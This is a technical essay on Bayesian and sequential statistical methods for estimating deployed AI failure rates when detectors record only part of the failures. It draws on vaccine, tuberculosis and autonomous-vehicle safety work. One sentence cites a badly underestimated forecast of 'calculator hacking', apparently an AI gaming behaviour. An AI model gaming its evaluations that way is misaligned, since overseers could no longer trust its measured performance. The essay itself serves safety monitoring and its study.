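### Sequential tests for AI failures

Gandhi and colleagues found 18 studies of this kind of rapid monitoring from 2018 to mid-2024, and all of them covered only vaccines. The method also seems to have no published uses on AI incidents. It suits vaccines because many people receive them in a short time and the harms of interest usually appear within days. Harmful chatbot replies fit this pattern well, but faulty code that breaks a year later does not.

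The greatest danger for AI developers is that their estimate of the recording probability is wrong or that the probability changes. Suppose the developer in the monthly example expects one recorded failure a month because it thinks it records 21% of failures. If it records 42%, the count will grow twice as fast as expected, and the developer will have a 60% chance of a false alarm within six months even though its forecast of actual failures was right. The test guarantees the 5% limit on false alarms only when the expected count is correct.

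*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how, when vaccine researchers first tried sequential monitoring, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected from trials. Recorded seizures had risen over time, most likely because the health-care organisations had become better at collecting data. A developer that improves its detector during monitoring could wrongly conclude that its newest model is its worst. It should run the old detector alongside the new one until the monitoring period ends.

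Counts can also change after a test. In the monthly example, four failures in the first month raise an alarm. If reviewers later decide that one was harmless, three would not have been enough, since the chance of three or more without a real increase is 8%. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) propose deciding in advance how many recorded events might prove false and setting the limits to allow for them. A developer that allows for one such mistake in the first month would wait for a fifth failure before raising the alarm. It would then have to monitor for longer to keep the same chance of detecting a real increase.

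## Updating a pre-release estimate with incompletely recorded failures

Bayesian updating gives the developer a better forecast, while observed-to-expected analysis can only show that the existing one looks wrong. The developer writes the forecast as a prior over possible failure rates and combines it with the observed failure count to get a posterior, which shows how plausible each rate is given that count.

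### The gamma-Poisson update

Let r be the true failure rate per million conversations. A gamma prior has two settings, a and b, and gives each rate a weight proportional to

**r^(a−1) × e^(−br)**

The prior's mean is a/b. In the running example, the forecast was 1 failure per million, so the developer could choose a = 1 and b = 1, which gives a 95% range from 0.03 to 3.7 failures per million.

If the effective exposure is E million conversations, the Poisson chance of recording k failures is proportional to r^k × e^(−rE). Multiplying this by the prior gives

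**r^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+E)r)**

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + E in place of b. The updated mean is therefore

**(a + k) / (b + E)**

The prior acts like a record of *a* failures in *b* million earlier conversations, here one failure in one million. The table shows the updated mean after 100 million conversations.

| Failures in the record | If the developer records every failure | If it records 21% |
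|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7/101, or 0.07 | 7/22, or 0.32 |
| 0 | 1/101, or 0.01 | 1/22, or 0.05 |

With a recording probability of 21%, the 95% range after six records is 0.13 to 0.59. The mean is 0.32, slightly higher than the 0.29 estimated from the count alone, because the pre-release forecast was higher.

### When the recording probability is uncertain

Suppose the developer considers recording probabilities of 0.05, 0.21 and 0.5 equally likely. For each, it calculates the chance of exactly six records. Under the pre-release prior for the failure rate, this is 1/(1 + E) × (E/(1 + E))^6, where E is the expected number of records at that recording probability. It then divides each chance by the sum of all three to get the new weights.

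| Recording probability | Chance of six records | Weight before | Weight after | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| 0.21 | 3.4% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Averaging the three rates with the new weights gives 0.73 per million, with a 95% range of about 0.09 to 2.0. The developer expected 1 per million before release, so three months of public use have barely changed its estimate.

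The weight on poor detection rose from a third to a half, although nobody examined the detector. The forecast implied 100 failures, and recording only six of 100 is more likely if the detector is bad. A more confident forecast would strengthen this effect, and a developer that trusts its forecast enough will attribute any low count to poor monitoring. With a = 10 and b = 10, which has the same mean but a much narrower range, the weight on 0.05 would rise to 95% and the updated mean would be 1.04.

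### Why more traffic does not help

We can estimate only the product of the failure rate and the recording probability from the count, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. A rate of 1.2 per million with 5% of failures recorded fits the count as well as a rate of 0.12 per million with 50% recorded, however much traffic there is.

Suppose the developer waits until it has 60 records from a billion conversations. The weights become 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and the mean is 0.74. With unlimited traffic, the posterior would concentrate on three rates, 1.2, 0.29 and 0.12, and the developer still wouldn't know which was right.

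Evidence about the recording process does separate them. If the developer plants 20 failures and four are recorded, the weight on 0.21 rises to 90% and the mean falls from 0.73 to 0.39. If planted failures are as hard to detect as real ones, these 20 do far more to separate the possibilities than the extra 900 million conversations. Risk-weighted audits and overlapping sources can also help, though each method has limits.

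### Tuberculosis in Brazil

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* applies this reasoning to tuberculosis cases in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. In its model, the true number of cases depends on conditions such as unemployment and crowding, and the chance that a case is reported depends on how often patients begin treatment within a day, a sign of how well the local health service works.

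Brazil had no complete counts for individual regions, so the researchers used World Health Organization estimates that the country had detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in the three years. From these figures they built a prior for the reporting probability in a typical region, then widened it to a range of roughly 69% to 96%. They concluded that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year. Regions where few patients got prompt treatment had about two-thirds the reporting probability of regions where most did.

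In tests on simulated data, such a model's ranges usually contained the true value unless the prior for reporting was both narrow and wrong. Adding some regions with complete counts reduced the uncertainty more than narrowing the prior did. For an AI developer, the equivalent of such a region would be a portion of traffic in which reviewers find every failure.

The model alone also can't determine whether a factor affects the disease or the reporting. An AI developer would have the same problem with business customers, who may run riskier tasks and also check the results more carefully. A later extension, *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019), handles delays and under-reporting together, but it still needs an informative prior when nobody has observed any true counts.

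### How wide the prior should be

The best guide to how wide a prior should be is how wrong earlier forecasts were. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rate, but their forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Under the prior with a = 1 and b = 1, the chance of an underestimate that large is about one in a billion. This prior allows for rates far below the forecast but gives almost no probability to rates far above it.

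A log-normal prior with a 95% range of a factor of ten in each direction would give the same error a probability of about 1 in 200, which is more realistic. The update would no longer have a simple formula, but a computer can calculate it by multiplying the prior by the Poisson probability at many possible rates. The gamma prior is still useful for showing how each assumption affects the result.

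### Discounting evidence from a different setting

Suppose the forecast came from a simulation in which the model failed 10 times in 10 million conversations, and reviewers caught every failure. If simulated conversations count as much as real ones, the prior has a = 10 and b = 10. But real users may behave differently from the simulation, so the developer may want to give the simulated conversations less weight.

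A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For Poisson counts, this multiplies both the old failures and the old exposure by that power. A power of 0.1 turns 10 failures in 10 million into 1 in 1 million, the prior used above. The table shows the updated mean when the developer records 21% of failures.

| Weight on the simulation | After 6 records | After 0 records |
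|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

The choice of weight changes the updated estimate by a factor of nearly 70 when there are no recorded failures, but by less than a factor of two when there are six.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single unknown rate, the rule is

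**1 / (useful exposure) = 1 / (old exposure) + 2D**

where D measures how much the old and new settings differ per unit of exposure. If the true rate is 1 per million in simulation and 2 per million in real use, D is about 0.31 per million conversations. The 10 million simulated conversations are then worth about 1.4 million real ones, a weight of 0.14. Even an unlimited simulation would be worth only about 1.6 million.

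The rule assumes large samples, so it is only a rough guide when there are few failures. The developer also has to guess D, perhaps from its past forecasting errors. A rough guess may be enough, since Reznik shows that using twice the ideal weight makes predictions only slightly worse.

A developer can also treat the weight as unknown and estimate it partly from the new data. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, proved that this approach discounts the old data even when old and new agree perfectly. It is also unlikely to work well for a developer with one forecast and one small count, because these contain very little information about how similar the two settings are.

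Medical researchers use these methods to add data from patients in earlier trials to a new trial. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that US regulators now recommend Bayesian methods for analysing trials, and that their guidance allows older data to carry less weight. The review also warns that careless use of older data can bias the result when the old and new data conflict.

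### When the forecast and the count disagree

Prior-data conflict occurs when the data support rates that the prior treated as nearly impossible. The standard check is to calculate how improbable the observed count was under the prior. With the simulation at full weight and a recording probability of 0.21, the expected number of records is 21, and the probability of six or fewer is 1.2%.

The update still produces an estimate, with a mean of 0.52 and a 95% range of 0.30 to 0.80. This range excludes the forecast of 1 and, barely, the estimate of 0.29 from the count alone, so the result is a compromise that neither source supports. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) explains that priors like the gamma always compromise in this way, whereas priors that leave more probability for extreme values lose influence when they conflict with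 the data.

*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends checking the model before concluding that the prior is wrong. For AI failures, that means checking the recording probability first. If that probability was actually 0.10, the chance of six or fewer recorded failures would be 23%, and the count would not conflict with the prior.

If the recording probability turns out to be accurate, the developer can switch to a weaker prior, as *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests. But choosing the new prior after seeing the count lets the developer pick one that gives a convenient answer.

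A mixture prior avoids this because the developer fixes it in advance. Suppose it gives 80% weight to the confident forecast and 20% to the vague forecast with a = 1 and b = 1. The 20% is the developer's estimate of the chance that the simulation was irrelevant. After six records, the weight on the vague forecast rises to 59% and the mean falls from 0.52 to 0.40. If there were only one record instead of six, the vague forecast would have 99% of the weight.

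### Conservative Bayesian inference

All these priors require the developer to state a probability for every possible rate, which no one knows enough to do. Researchers who assess safety-critical software, such as the shutdown systems of nuclear plants, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then reports the least favourable conclusion that any prior compatible with those beliefs would give.

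A strong belief that software is reliable can justify only a weak claim about its chance of failure. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an engineer who is 99% confident that software fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and who therefore treats once in 1,000 as a safe assumption. There is a 1% chance that the engineer is wrong, and the belief doesn't limit how often the software would fail in that case. If it would fail every time, the overall chance of failure on the next use is just over 1%, about ten times the rate the engineer assumed was safe.

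Operation without failures quickly rules out such extremes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how many miles a self-driving car must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average US driver:

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics, with no prior | 275 million |
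| Conservative, with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | 69 million |
| Conservative, with 10% prior confidence of the same | 476 million |

For the 69 million, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the target of 100 times safer. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, where bad cars are hardest to tell from good ones. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of a safe car are

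**(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((h − g)n)**

where h is the human death rate per mile and g is the target. At 69 million miles the odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%.

The calculation assumes that somebody records every death. If an AI developer applied the same figures to failures per conversation but recorded only 21% of them, it would need about 330 million conversations with no recorded failures.

A single recorded failure greatly increases the mileage needed to support a safety claim. To support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues would require 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. After a death, the worst-case prior puts the 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessor allowed, where even one death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car.

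Evidence about an old version also carries over poorly to a new one. Suppose a company updates a car that has driven the required 69 million miles. If assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it still has to drive about 19 million miles. If they are only 80% confident, it has to drive about 170 million. That is more than the old version had to drive, because the assessors have no separate confidence that the new version meets the target.

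*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar limit for a car that moves to a new setting. With 90% confidence that the new setting was no more dangerous than the old one, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in the old setting counted as only about 120 in the new one. An AI developer that releases a model every ten weeks would lose evidence in this way with each release.

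No prior is pessimistic for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question, such as the average failure rate, can give a falsely reassuring answer to another, such as whether the rate is below a limit. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs which omit the type of each failure can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

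### If the prior decides the answer

The strongest objection to this method is that catastrophic failures are so rare that the record will almost certainly be empty. Suppose one expert expects 1 failure per billion conversations and another expects 100 per billion, and both use gamma priors with a = 1. After 100 million conversations with no recorded failures and a recording probability of 0.21, the first expert's estimate has barely changed, to 0.98 per billion, and the second's has fallen to 32 per billion. The estimates still differ by a factor of 33.

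The conservative method doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues note that no amount of driving without a death could support a claim stronger than the target in the original belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's partial beliefs will strongly influence the result when targets are extremely demanding.

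One response is to estimate only the chance of operating for a limited period without an accident, then extend the period as safe use accumulates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this approach, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument about aircraft. Test flights can't show that a new type will never crash from a software fault, but they may justify flying a small fleet for six months, and those flights then provide evidence for the next six months.

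Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model cannot fail in a certain way, and assumes nothing about the failure rate if it can. After n conversations without a failure, the worst-case chance that the next n will also be free of failures is 97%, and for the next 10n it is 93%. If the developer records only 21% of failures and the record is empty after n conversations, the worst-case chance for the next n drops to 94%. The worst-case risk of a failure therefore rises from 2.6% to 5.9%.

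This argument is weaker for language models than for conventional software, which can be free of a given fault. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, so "cannot fail" would have to mean "fails too rarely to matter during the model's lifetime". Someone also has to accept the risk of the first period. That may be reasonable for a fleet of 50 cars, but a popular AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks unless its developer limits the release.

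A developer can also count milder, more frequent failures, such as near misses. These provide more data, but the developer then needs to know how often a near miss becomes a disaster. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on trends in how often human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars.

An empty record can't settle a dispute about one-in-a-billion failures, so the objection holds for them. It is much weaker for the failures in the running example, where the count is informative and the main uncertainty is the recording probability.

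### False alarms and clusters

The updates so far assume that all six records are real and independent. If the false-alarm term in the central equation is two records per quarter instead of zero, and the recording probability is 0.21, the updated mean falls from 0.32 to 0.22. This drop is slightly less than a third because the prior still contributes its one failure. If the number of false alarms is uncertain, the developer should average over its possible values, as it did for the recording probability.

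Clustered failures widen the range. Suppose the six records came from two users with three failures each, and the developer records either all of a user's failures or none. The record then contains two independent events. A simple correction is to divide both the count and the effective exposure by three, giving 2 events in 7 million conversations. With the same prior, the mean is 0.38 and the 95% range is 0.08 to 0.90, compared with 0.13 to 0.59 for independent failures.

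Assessors of conventional software face the same problem when one fault causes several failures in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to such cases. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites work showing that even small departures from independence can greatly affect the conclusions.

### The steps in order

1. Before release, define the failure, the period and the unit of exposure. Write down the forecast, how uncertain it is and how much weight it should get.
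2. Estimate the recording probability from audits, planted failures or other evidence that doesn't rely on the forecast. Keep the full range of plausible values.
3. Count the records. Estimate how many are false, and group those that share a user or a cause.
4. Calculate how surprising the count was under the prior. If it was very surprising, look for a fault in the recording process before changing the forecast.
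5. Update the forecast for each plausible recording probability, then average the results using their new weights.
6. Repeat the calculation with other priors and other assumptions about the record, and publish all the results.

For the running example, the last step would produce a table like this one. Each figure is the updated mean number of failures per million conversations after six recorded failures in 100 million conversations. The columns show how much weight the developer gives to its simulation, which found 10 failures in 10 million conversations.

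| Assumption about the record | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 5% of failures | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Contains 21% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Contains 50% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Contains 5%, 21% or 50%, equally likely beforehand | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Contains 21%, plus two false records on average | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Contains 21%, in groups of three | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

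The estimates differ by a factor of 10, mostly because of the recording probability. Raising it from 5% to 50% divides the estimate by 4 to 10, depending on the column. Raising the weight on the simulation from 0.01 to 1 changes the estimate by at most a factor of 4. A developer with time to improve only one input should therefore plant more failures or audit more conversations rather than refine the forecast.
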